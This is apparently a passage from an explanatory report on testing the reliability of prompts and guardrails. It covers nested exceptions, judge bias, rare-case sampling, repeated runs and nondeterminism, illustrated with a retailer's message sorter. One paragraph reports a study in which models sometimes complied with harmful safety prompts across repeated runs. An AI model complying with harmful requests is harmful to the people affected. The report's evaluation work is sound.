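GPT-5.5 got 54.0% of the lists right with 16.1 rules, which corresponds to a p of about 96% per rule. At that rate, it would get 33% right with 28.7 rules, close to the 35.3% it achieved when exceptions were added, so the longer list alone could explain the drop. The same calculation predicts 38% for Claude Opus 4.7, but it got 30.4%, so the exceptions probably lowered its score beyond the effect of length. Invented concepts lowered GPT-5.5's score far more than length can explain, since the formula predicts 28% for 33 rules and it got 12.9%.

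Errors in the answer key also lower the scores. Three models voted on each label, and experts who reviewed a random sample agreed with the labels more than 90% of the time. If one label in 50 were wrong, a perfect guardrail would match every label in only 72% of the cases with separate rules. Some of the judgements are also subtle, as the remark about verification shows. Zhang and colleagues did not test trained people on the same task, so the scores do not show how far the models are from human performance.

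#### Common misreadings

Zhang and colleagues also examined samples of GPT-5.5's errors. In each of these cases, the model reported a breach that had not happened:

| What the model overlooked | The rule | What happened in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the view | The chatbot must not suggest that an AI could earn co-authorship by the amount of text it writes | The chatbot mentioned that some people might argue this, then said that most guidelines rule it out |
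| A qualifier | The chatbot must not give exact deadlines for deleting biometric data | The chatbot suggested deleting it "after the event, perhaps" |
| A condition that did not hold | An exception applies if the user asks exclusively about an ethical question | The user asked about the ethics once, but also asked for detailed criteria |

Each of these three errors was the most common for its type of rule, accounting for 43% to 58% of the sampled failures for that type. In all three, GPT-5.5 matched words in the rule to words in the conversation but missed a detail that changed the outcome.

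The retailer can expect similar mistakes with messages like "The ladder snapped but luckily nobody was hurt" and "it would hurt my business to return these desks", which both contain the word "hurt". A rule can address such cases, for example by stating that a figure of speech does not count. But each added rule makes the prompt longer and gives the model another condition to judge.

### Longer rulebooks and how to organise them

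*RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much adding irrelevant rules worsens models' answers. It gave 11 models a scenario, a question and 200 rules, only five of which were needed for the answer. Another model scored the answers out of 100 using a detailed guide. The highest average was 53.8 (GPT-5.5) when the five rules came from the same kind of document, and 50.3 (Claude Opus 4.6) when they came from different kinds.

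About 72% of answers left out at least one of the five relevant rules. MiniMax-M2.7 cited 84.8% of the relevant rules when the prompt contained only those, and 58.5% when it contained all 200. Of the answers that cited all five, 66% applied at least one of them wrongly.

Exceptions were the hardest kind of rule, applied correctly 34.6% of the time. When each rule depended on the result of the one before, scores fell from 68.1 for two-step chains to 31.2 for four-step chains. Yu and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning where they could, which probably lowered the scores. In the guardrail test, raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting helped little with separate rules, but added 5.5 points with exceptions and 14.5 with invented concepts, on a measure that tolerates small mismatches.

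Organising the policy text can help a lot. Zhang and colleagues also had models judge one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered. On the policies with exceptions, exact matches rose from 2.0% to 42.3% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120B and from 35.3% to 51.5% for GPT-5.5. The smaller model could apply most of the rules but could not work out how they fitted together. GPT-5.5 did no better with this method on invented concepts (12.1%) and slightly worse on separate rules (47.8%). The method also takes about 29 requests per conversation for a policy of 29 rules.

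The retailer's five rules fit easily in one prompt. As the list grows, the retailer should put each exception directly under the rule it changes and remove rules that no longer apply. It can also check a critical rule in a separate request, for example by asking whether the message reports an injury. That request needs only the definition of an injury, so the model can't overlook the rule among the others.

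### Exceptions to exceptions

Suppose the injury team asks not to receive messages about cases it is already handling, unless the customer reports a new symptom. The retailer's rule would then have an exception with its own exception:

| Someone was hurt | The team has an open case | New symptom | Choose injury? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | No |
| Yes | No | Either | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
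| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested rules of this shape. Their company, Aethis, sells a rule engine, software that applies rules as code, so it benefits if language models do badly. The hardest test used an invented law on certifying spacecraft crews:

1. An applicant needs 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
2. Applicants aged 60 or over are exempt from that requirement.
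3. The age exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
4. Anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt, whatever their age or mission.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 cases correctly. Simpson and colleagues ran each of the other seven cases ten times, and the model got all 70 runs wrong. For example, it rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence, who qualifies under the last rule. It seemed to treat that exemption as dependent on age. A majority vote over repeated runs would not have helped, because the model made the same mistake every time.

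GPT-5.4 got all 68 spacecraft cases right with the same prompt. The strongest models also made no mistakes on two sets of questions about real British citizenship rules, which offered several ways to qualify but had no nested exceptions. Simpson and colleagues wrote 20 of the 68 spacecraft cases after seeing how models failed, so the error rate on ordinary cases would probably be lower.

#### A prompt that fixed one error and caused another

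Simpson and colleagues then wrote a prompt aimed at the fault. It told the model to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about chains of exceptions. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 were:

| Prompt | Eligible applicants rejected | Ineligible applicants accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 0 | 61 of 68 (89.7%) |
| With the warning | 4 | 20 | 44 of 68 (64.7%) |

The warning was accurate, but the model now granted exemptions too freely. It accepted applicants with 499 hours and applicants with expired medical certificates. GPT-5.4, which had nothing to fix, went from 68 correct to 67.

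Simpson and colleagues systematically tested only this corrective prompt, and a better one may exist. Still, the retailer faces the same risk whenever it adds a sentence to fix a known error. With an instruction to take skin complaints seriously, the model might catch the rash from the mattress but also send questions about leather care to the injury team. The retailer should therefore rerun its harmless messages after each such change, as well as the ones it was trying to fix.

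### Same model name, different answers

Simpson and colleagues repeated the spacecraft test in April 2026, using the same model names and the original prompt:

| Model | Correct in March | Correct in April |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |

On a test about construction insurance, GPT-5.4 went from 56 of 58 correct to all 58. Simpson and colleagues found no announcement of a new version in either case and conclude that the models changed without notice.

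Sonnet's two extra errors could be chance. Opus's improvement is much harder to explain that way, since the model had failed the same seven cases in all 70 runs. The provider could have changed the model or how it runs, or the test software could have differed. Simpson and colleagues describe the software as unchanged, but they had already corrected a GPT-5.3 score from 27% to 64% after finding a configuration error. They also withdrew a finding about GPT-5.4 that they could not reproduce.

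Whatever the cause, a measured rate can go out of date even if nobody edits the prompt. The change can be for the worse. A correction can also remain in the prompt after the fault it was written for has gone, which might leave the retailer with only the side effects. The retailer should record the date and exact model version with every test result, and repeat the test on a schedule. It can retest a model only while the provider still offers it. Simpson and colleagues could not retest GPT-5.3, because OpenAI had withdrawn it by April.

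### Why do models handle some exceptions so well?

In *CONTEXTADAPT*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) found far lower error rates. They gave 12 models dilemmas from medicine, law, finance and national security, 24 of which tested an exception to a professional rule. In one of the 24, a solicitor's client is unconscious in hospital on the day of a filing deadline, and it is uncontroversial that the solicitor should file without instructions. In a contrasting case, the client has only missed two calls and there is no deadline, so the solicitor should keep trying to reach them.

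In 3.5% of the relevant responses, the models missed an exception that applied, and in 1.3% they invoked one that did not. The models included small ones such as Llama 3.1 8B as well as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

Several differences in the tests could explain the gap:

- **Familiarity.** The dilemmas follow published professional codes, which the models had probably met in training. The prompt did not include the codes. The spacecraft law and the invented safety concepts existed only in the prompt.
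- **Number of decisions.** Each dilemma called for one decision about one exception, whereas a guardrail had to judge about 29 rules and lost the case if it got one wrong.
- **Nesting.** The spacecraft law had an exception to an exception, and a further exemption that overrode both.
- **Marking.** Three language models judged the replies and gave half marks for a hedged answer. The other two tests compared each answer with a fixed key.

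No experiment has varied these one at a time, so how much each matters is unknown. Familiarity may be the main cause, because it would also explain the steep drop with invented concepts in the guardrail test. If so, the retailer's rule about injuries should be easy for a model to follow, since it matches common sense. The rule about open cases is an internal convention that no model could know, so it needs more testing.

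The same study also found a weakness in how models apply familiar rules. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi wrote low-stakes and high-stakes versions of some dilemmas in which the correct action was the same. Averaged over all models, 93.7% of answers were appropriate when the stakes were high and 83.4% when they were low. In the medical dilemmas about honesty, Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% when the consequences of staying silent were serious and 8.8% when they were minor. In the medical dilemmas about confidentiality, 10 of the 12 models instead did worse when the stakes were high, because they tended to disclose information they should have protected.

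The retailer's rule covers anyone who was hurt, however slightly. A model might apply it to a deep cut but not to a bruise. Adding "however minor" to the rule may help, and the retailer's tests should include trivial injuries.

### Moving the rules into code

The retailer does not need a language model to work out how its exceptions combine. One line of code can do it:

```
injury = someone_hurt and (not open_case or new_symptom)
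```

The model would fill in two true-or-false fields, `someone_hurt` and `new_symptom`. The retailer's database would supply `open_case`, and the code would set the category from these three values. The code always applies each exception in full and gives the same result for the same values. If a category is wrong, staff can see which value caused the error.

This approach is older than language models. Simpson and colleagues recount that in 1986, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and others turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program. Since 2020, a movement called Rules as Code has promoted publishing laws as code that computers can run, with government programmes in New Zealand, France and Germany. In the Aethis system, a language model drafts the code from the legal text, and experts write test cases that the code must pass before anyone uses it.

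The engine got all 225 cases in Simpson and colleagues' own benchmark right, but the answer key came from the same formal rules that the engine runs, so a perfect score shows only that it runs them consistently. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the engine guarantees only that it executes the rules correctly, not that the earlier steps are right. If the model misses a section of the law or translates a rule wrongly, the engine will return the same wrong answer every time.

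A second, more informative test used 949 questions from LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks by other researchers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each text and filled in the facts, and the engine applied the rule. Together they got 94.8% of the questions right. Answering alone, Sonnet 4.6 got 91.8%, Claude Opus 4.7 got 92.6%, and GPT-5.4 got 62.7%, though Simpson and colleagues attribute most of GPT-5.4's errors to the format of the prompt.

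Moving the rule into code therefore removed about a third of Sonnet's errors. The rest must have come from misread facts or from the way the rules were drafted, which code cannot fix. The model still has to judge, for example, whether "hurt" covers a rash from a mattress. For the retailer's present prompt, where one rule overrides the others, code would add little to a strong model. It becomes worthwhile once rules have exceptions, and it takes only a few lines.

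### Training on the rare cases

Training can also teach a model to handle cases that are rare in the available data. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *EDGEGEN*, generate such cases from a written policy. They work at SAP, a business software company, and their models are agents that look up and change records, such as airline bookings. The procedure has four main steps:

1. A language model extracts up to five rules from the agent's policy, such as one on who can get a refund.
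2. The program lists every combination of those rules, up to 32, and drops the impossible ones.
3. For each remaining combination, it finds suitable database records and writes a request that tempts the agent to break the rules.
4. It checks that the facts in the request match the database and that a correct response is possible.

GPT-5.4 then attempted 15 of these tasks eight times each, and the researchers trained six smaller models on its successful attempts. On ten airline tasks written by people, average progress (1 means full completion) rose from 0.26 to 0.37 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.43 to 0.56 for the small Gemma-4-e4b. It rose only from 0.81 to 0.82 for Qwen3.5-35B, the largest model. With ten test tasks, a difference of 0.01 is too small to show a benefit, so the evidence of a benefit is limited to small models.

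The retailer can use the list of combinations without training anything. Its nested rule depends on three yes-or-no facts, so there are eight combinations, and the retailer can write a few messages for each to use as examples or tests. But cases generated from a policy can only test rules that the policy contains. This method would not have produced the case of the ladder that broke without hurting anyone before the retailer had thought of it.

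#### Would a trained classifier do better?

A company can also train a classifier, which learns to assign labels from thousands of labelled cases and needs no written policy. Most guardrails work this way. Zhang and colleagues describe these classifiers as effective for specific safety tasks but limited to the categories they learned, so a new policy can require collecting new labels and retraining.

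Training a model to judge safety does not necessarily make it good at following a new policy. Zhang and colleagues tested five guardrail models that accept a written policy, giving them one rule at a time along with the relevant text. Averaged over the three kinds of policy, gpt-oss-safeguard-120B matched the whole answer key in 32.3% of cases, compared with 37.1% for GPT-5.5. Three others, FlexGuard, DynaGuard and ShieldLM, scored 11.4%, 2.2% and 0.0%. These models are much smaller than GPT-5.5, so size may explain part of the gap.

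This comparison does not show whether a classifier trained on one company's own cases would beat a prompt containing that company's rules. Every conversation in the test had its own policies, so there was nothing to train such a classifier on. For the retailer, the answer probably depends on the category. It has plenty of past messages about billing and delivery, and a small classifier trained on them could be cheap and accurate. But staff would have to read about 100,000 random messages to collect 500 injury reports. Training on realistic proportions can also make a model worse at the rare class, as the experiment with rare kinds of image showed.

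The retailer would also have to retrain a classifier if the injury team changed its mind about near misses such as the ladder. If the rule is in the prompt or in code, the retailer can change it in a minute and use its labelled injury reports to check that the new rule works.

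## How should a claim that a prompt is reliable be tested?

To test a claim such as "our framework gives 98% accuracy", a reader needs to know what counted as a success, which inputs the test used, how many times each input was run, what the baseline was, and which model version produced the answers. The figure is also weak evidence about rare cases, such as the furniture retailer's injury reports.

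### What counted as a success?

For the retailer, "98% accurate" could mean that 98% of replies fit the schema, 98% of the categories are right, or 98% of whole objects are right. If each of the three fields were right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole object would be right only about 94% of the time.

The figure also depends on how often a model must succeed to pass a question. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 PhD-level science questions, each with four possible answers. They asked every question 100 times at temperature zero. With the standard prompt for this test, GPT-4o's score depended on the rule for passing a question:

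| To pass, the model must be right in | Questions GPT-4o passed |
|---|---|
| All 100 runs | About 30% |
| At least 90 runs | About 36% |
| At least 51 runs | About 47% |

Meincke and colleagues compare these scores with 25%, the result of a random guess, and find no significant advantage for GPT-4o under the strictest rule. That comparison is too harsh, because someone who guessed afresh in every run would almost never be right 100 times in a row and so would pass close to 0% of the questions. The 25% baseline applies only to a guesser who picks one letter for each question and repeats it in every run.

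The answer key can be wrong too. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave questions from 15 popular tests to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. In the reading tests, up to 30% of the questions had problems, such as several acceptable answers. On most of the 15 tests, more than half of the apparent failures came from bad questions or wrong labels. But some failures were real. For example, given a sentence about someone who stirred their coffee with a pen, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered that the pen, not the coffee, "got full of ink".

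If staff mislabelled one in 50 of the retailer's test messages, a perfect sorter would score 98%. The retailer should recheck every message where the sorter and the label disagree. It should also recheck some where they agree, because both can make the same mistake.

#### When a model does the marking

Code can compare a category with the label that staff chose, but a summary has many acceptable wordings, so testers often have another model judge it. Suppose the judge accepts a share q1 of the right answers and rejects a share q0 of the wrong ones. If the true accuracy is a, the judge will report

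```
p = a × q1 + (1 − a) × (1 − q0)
```

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates this with a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. By the formula, its reports would be:

| True accuracy | Accuracy the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 98% | 89% |

This judge raises low scores and lowers high ones. It also shrinks differences, so a real gain of ten points appears as six. Solving the formula for a corrects the score:

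```
a = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)
```

To estimate q0 and q1, people have to mark a sample of the same answers. The correction also assumes that the judge errs at the same rates for every prompt being compared. If the judge favours longer or tidier answers, one prompt can appear better than another when it isn't. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), judges remain inaccurate even after researchers optimise the judges' prompts or fine-tune them on human labels.

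Judges also overlook some errors more than others. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that model judges of AI-written clinical notes tend to miss what a note leaves out. A judge might likewise accept a summary for the retailer that describes the broken chair but omits the cut hand.

### Which inputs did the test use?

An average can hide large effects on individual inputs. Meincke and colleagues compared a prompt that began "Please answer the following question" with one that began "I order you to answer the following question". Over all 198 questions, GPT-4o did about equally well with both. But on one question it was right 61 percentage points more often with "please", and on another it was right 63 points more often with the order. These are the largest differences in each direction, but with 100 runs per prompt they are too large to be chance. Nobody could have predicted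 which wording would suit which question, so the finding gives prompt writers no usable rule.

An instruction on how to format the answer had a more consistent effect. With it, GPT-4o's pass rate was 8.6 percentage points higher when a pass required a correct answer in all 100 runs. When a pass required only a majority of correct runs, the rate was 1.5 points higher, which could be due to chance. The instruction seems to have made the answers vary less between runs without much changing which answer the model usually gave.

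#### How many rare cases does a test need?

A random test of 1,000 messages would contain about five injury reports. Suppose the sorter gets all five right. If its true failure rate on injury reports is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)^n. The usual upper limit for f is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − f)^n = 0.05,  so  f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

For n = 5, the limit is 45%, because a sorter that misses 45% of injury reports would still get all five right one time in 20.

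| Injury reports, all sorted correctly | Failure rate could still be | Random messages needed to find that many |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 1,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 6,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 20,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 60,000 |

Above about 30 cases, the limit is close to 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. The retailer should ask the same about its labels, because the test won't count a missed injury as a failure if the labels missed it too. For 99% confidence instead of 95%, the retailer can replace 0.05 with 0.01 in the formula, and it will then need about 460 reports to show a failure rate below 1%.

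Testing 300 reports is enough only if the sorter makes no mistakes. With one mistake, the retailer would need about 475 reports to show a failure rate below 1%, and with two, about 630. A sorter with a true failure rate of 0.5% meets the target, but it would sort 300 reports without a mistake only 22% of the time. The retailer should therefore collect more than 300 if it can.

Repeated runs can't replace testing on more messages. Running the sorter 60 times on each of five messages would produce 300 answers, but they would show only how it handles those five.

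#### Oversampling

The retailer can avoid reading 60,000 messages by oversampling, which means collecting the rare cases separately. The injury team's past cases may already include 300 reports. If they do not, staff can search the archive for words such as "hurt", "doctor" and "rash". If the search returned 3,000 of the 60,000 messages, they would have to read only those.

The search could miss the same injuries that the sorter misses, such as those that customers describe in unusual words. Suppose staff checked 1,000 of the other 57,000 messages and found no injury. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the 57,000, or about 170 messages, could still be injury reports, when the whole archive should contain about 300. Adding cases from records such as phone calls, refunds and insurance claims is safer, because those records do not depend on the customer's wording.

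An oversampled test also has the wrong proportions, so the retailer should weight its results by the base rate:

```
overall accuracy = 0.005 × accuracy on injury reports
                 + 0.995 × accuracy on other messages
```

Injury reports contribute at most half a point to this total, so the retailer should report accuracy on them separately. It also needs an ordinary random sample to measure false alarms. Even 300 injury reports provide little information about accuracy on each kind of injury. If one in 20 describes a skin reaction, the test has 15 such reports, and zero errors in 15 would still be consistent with a failure rate of 18%.

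Some failures, such as one that occurs once in many millions of replies, are too rare to measure even with oversampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate the probability of such failures by exploring the model's internal states. Customers of a commercial provider can't use this method because they don't have access to the model's internals.

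#### Tuning on the test set

Trying many prompts on one test and reporting the best score inflates the result. Suppose the retailer tries 20 versions of its prompt on 100 messages, and each version has a true accuracy of 96%. If the versions' errors were independent, there would be a more than 99% chance that at least one version scored 98% or higher. In practice, versions of a prompt share many errors, which makes the inflation smaller.

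Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured this kind of luck. They used Gemma 3 12B to detect toxic comments and compared a starting prompt with 36 others, most of them from automatic optimisers. They scored each prompt by its lowest accuracy across eight groups of comments. The best of the 36 prompts beat the starting prompt by 1.9 points. By resampling the test data, they estimated that the best of 36 prompts would gain 2.7 points on average even if none were truly better. The 1.9-point gain is therefore no evidence of a better prompt. On a second dataset, about whether one sentence contradicts another, the best gain was larger than luck would explain.

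They also found a gain that showed up only partly in the worst-group score. On toxic comments in six languages, one prompt raised accuracy by 6.1 points on Amharic, which had been the worst language. The worst-language score rose by only 2.4 points, because accuracy on German fell and German became the worst language. Reporting accuracy for every group avoids this problem.

Small tests make it harder to pick the right prompt:

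- In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 examples right, but their scores on 120 new examples differed by 8.3 points.
- In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tuning on 20 medical consultations produced gains of five to seven points that disappeared on 47 new ones.
- In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 tuned prompts gained 7.9 points on average on the data used for tuning and 5.2 points on new data, so about two thirds of the gain was real.

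The remedy is to keep a final test set that isn't used to write or choose the prompt. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* recommends measuring the old prompt on that set before the search starts, and adopting a new prompt only if it scores better on the set. If the retailer looks at the errors on the final set and then edits the prompt, the set has become tuning data and the retailer needs a new one.

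### How many times did each input run?

One run per input measures average accuracy, but it cannot show whether a model fails on the same inputs every time. The measure pass^k is the probability that k runs of the same prompt are all correct. If each run is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

```
pass^k = p^k
```

A prompt that succeeds on 99% of calls will succeed on 16 calls in a row about 85% of the time. Pass^k is the probability that all k runs are correct, while the similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one is. A prompt that is right half the time has a pass^5 of 3% and a pass@5 of 97%, so a reader should check which measure a claim uses.

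Two sorters with the same single-run accuracy can behave very differently:

| | Always wrong on the same 2% of messages | Wrong 2% of the time on every message |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98% | 98% |
| Majority of three runs | 98% | 99.9% |
| All of 16 runs right | 98% | 72% |

If the retailer processes each message once, the two sorters make the same number of errors. Repeated runs show whether a majority vote would remove those errors, or whether the retailer needs a better rule or a different model.

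#### Humanity's First Exam

The largest recent test of this kind is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which comes mainly from Google DeepMind. It tests 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original prompt and three variants that require the same skill but change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout.

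Each model answered every prompt six times. For each prompt, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four answers drawn from the six would all be right. This is 1 if all six are right, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and zero otherwise. Multiplying the results for the four prompts gives the family's score, which is the chance that 16 answers are all right. A single wrong answer among a family's 24 therefore cuts its score from 1 to 1/3. These were the five best models:

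| Model | Single runs right | All 16 runs of a family right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Average | 96.9% | 85.8% |

All five models solved at least one prompt in every family. The lowest-ranked model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, got 68.7% of single runs right and 18.6% of families.

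GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8%, which would give about 70% for 16 runs if its errors were independent. It reached 92.4% because most of its errors came from a few prompts that it got wrong nearly every time. The estimate p^k is therefore often too low. Across the 18 models, about half of the loss in family score came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and half from prompts with mixed results.

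Failures also depended on small details of a prompt. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had one on only one of the four prompts. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The retailer should therefore test several versions of each unusual message, for example by changing the furniture, the length and who was hurt.

The scores probably understate how reliable the models are on everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed. Volunteers working without tools answered 90.8% of the families' original prompts correctly, although at least three of four people had solved each one. About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors in reading images, which a model sorting text messages would not make. On text-only families, the nine best models scored 83% to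 97%.

The marking also has a gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers, and Claude Fable 5.2 audited only those marked wrong. The audit found that about 3% of them might be acceptable, but it could not catch wrong answers that the judge had marked right.

Kelly and colleagues used no system prompt and no worked examples, so their benchmark compares models and cannot show whether a prompt framework would make them more consistent. Reasoning effort made a large difference for some models. Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the mathematical and symbolic task family rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort, while its score on images barely changed. A reliability claim should therefore state the effort setting.

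#### Other repeated-run studies

Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, ran GPT-4o 100 times at temperature 1 on each of 41 university questions about data science. They rated instability from 0, where every run got the same score, to 1, where the runs were split evenly between full marks and failure. Tasks on preparing data rated 0 when easy, 0.66 at medium difficulty and 0.81 when hard. Hard questions on fitting models to labelled data rated 1.00, so a single run was about equally likely to get full marks or fail. Each rating is based on only a few questions, because the 41 questions were divided among several task types and three levels of difficulty.

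Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran prompts about safety and security 100 times each. About 5.5% of the replies failed at temperature 0, for example by complying with a harmful request, and 7.6% failed at temperature 1. If every prompt failed 5.5% of the time, three runs of one prompt would show no failure 84% of the time. But 5.5% is an average over prompts, so it could include a few that failed in every run, which a single run of each would reveal.

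#### Why temperature zero does not make replies identical

Even at temperature zero, the same prompt often produces different replies, because the tokens' scores can change slightly between runs.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the changes to rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they are added can affect the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A provider processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds the numbers. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a prompt's scores can differ slightly from one hour to the next.

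Qwen3-235B gave 80 different replies when asked to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All the replies had the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After a software change that stopped the batch size from affecting the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the changed software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

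Changing the number or version of the graphics chips can also alter the replies, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Reasoning models are particularly affected, because a small early difference can redirect the whole chain of thought. Fixing the seed of the random number generator does not prevent this, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), because the seed controls only the random choice among tokens.

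As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out, a rounding difference can change the chosen token only if the two highest scores are close. The retailer's sorter should therefore give the same category every time for a clear complaint about billing, and change its answer mainly on borderline messages such as the joke about the wardrobe. Staff can find such messages by running the test several times and listing those whose category changes. Identical replies would make errors easier to reproduce but not less frequent.

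### What was the baseline?

A framework usually adds information as well as structure. Peng's baseline was a one-sentence request, so the test cannot separate the effect of the headings from the effect of the extra detail under them. A fair baseline would give the model the same facts in a plain paragraph. The company's own platform also generated the 5W3H prompts, which tended to be longer than the CO-STAR and RISEN prompts that the experimenters wrote by hand.

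The baseline prompt should also be tuned as much as the new one. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) found that optimising the prompts changed the ranking of models significantly, compared with using the same untuned prompt for all of them. The study used two tuning methods and did not repeat the tuning, so luck could explain part of the change. Unequal tuning can also skew a comparison of prompts, for example if someone spends a week on the new prompt and compares it with a first draft.

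A trivial change sometimes works as well as a new prompt. Marchenko and Somov included 11 edits that changed only one line, the rule for what the model should do when unsure. The retailer's version would be "if in doubt, choose injury", which would catch more injuries but also cause more false alarms. A framework has been shown to be useful only if it catches more injuries than this one-line edit at the same number of false alarms.

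### Which model version and which prompt?

A gain measured on one model may not carry over to another. Marchenko and Somov took four prompts that had significantly improved Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on its worst group and ran them unchanged on GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-235B. None of the gains held on either model, and two of the prompts made at least one of the models significantly worse.

The rest of the prompt can matter just as much. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tested STAR, a framework for prompting the model to work through the situation, task, action and result. The only test question was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there.

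| Model | Prompt around STAR | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 lines | 85% of 20 runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 lines | 100% of 100 runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 or more lines, two versions | 0% and 30% of 20 runs each |

The long prompt came from a working interview-coaching tool. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer before it reasons. In one run, the model first answered "Walk" and then correctly reasoned that the car had to be at the car wash. Jo's earlier study presented the short prompt's results as support for the tool's design, and the later paper corrects that. The test used only one question, so it cannot show how often this happens elsewhere, but it is a good reason to test the full prompt that will be used with customers.

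A fixed prompt and model name can give different results over time, because providers sometimes change a model without announcing it. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) runs about 100 short tests on leading models every day. In the second half of August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 often swapped places at the top. With one run a day, the benchmark cannot separate changes to a model from ordinary variation between runs. The retailer can estimate ordinary variation by running its own test five times on the first day. If a later score falls well outside the range of those five, the model or the software around it has probably changed.

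### Who ran the test?

Companies with a product to sell, including dottxt, Aethis and Peng's employer, ran several of the published tests of structured prompts and outputs. Peng's test shows no sign of favouring 5W3H over its rivals, which scored slightly higher. But the result that helps sales is the gain over a one-sentence request, which depended partly on the choice of baseline. Peng published the prompts and outputs, so others can repeat the scoring with a different judge.

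Model developers have a similar interest. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues point out that developers choose which results to publish. They cite a 2023 case in which Google reported that its Gemini model scored 71.8% on a general-knowledge test, while outside researchers measured 65.2%. Different prompts or settings could explain such a gap without intent to mislead.

The retailer can run a vendor's prompt and its own on the same injury reports and the same random sample of ordinary messages, using the model version it plans to deploy. Staff should label the messages before they see any output, and the people who mark the summaries should not know which prompt produced them.
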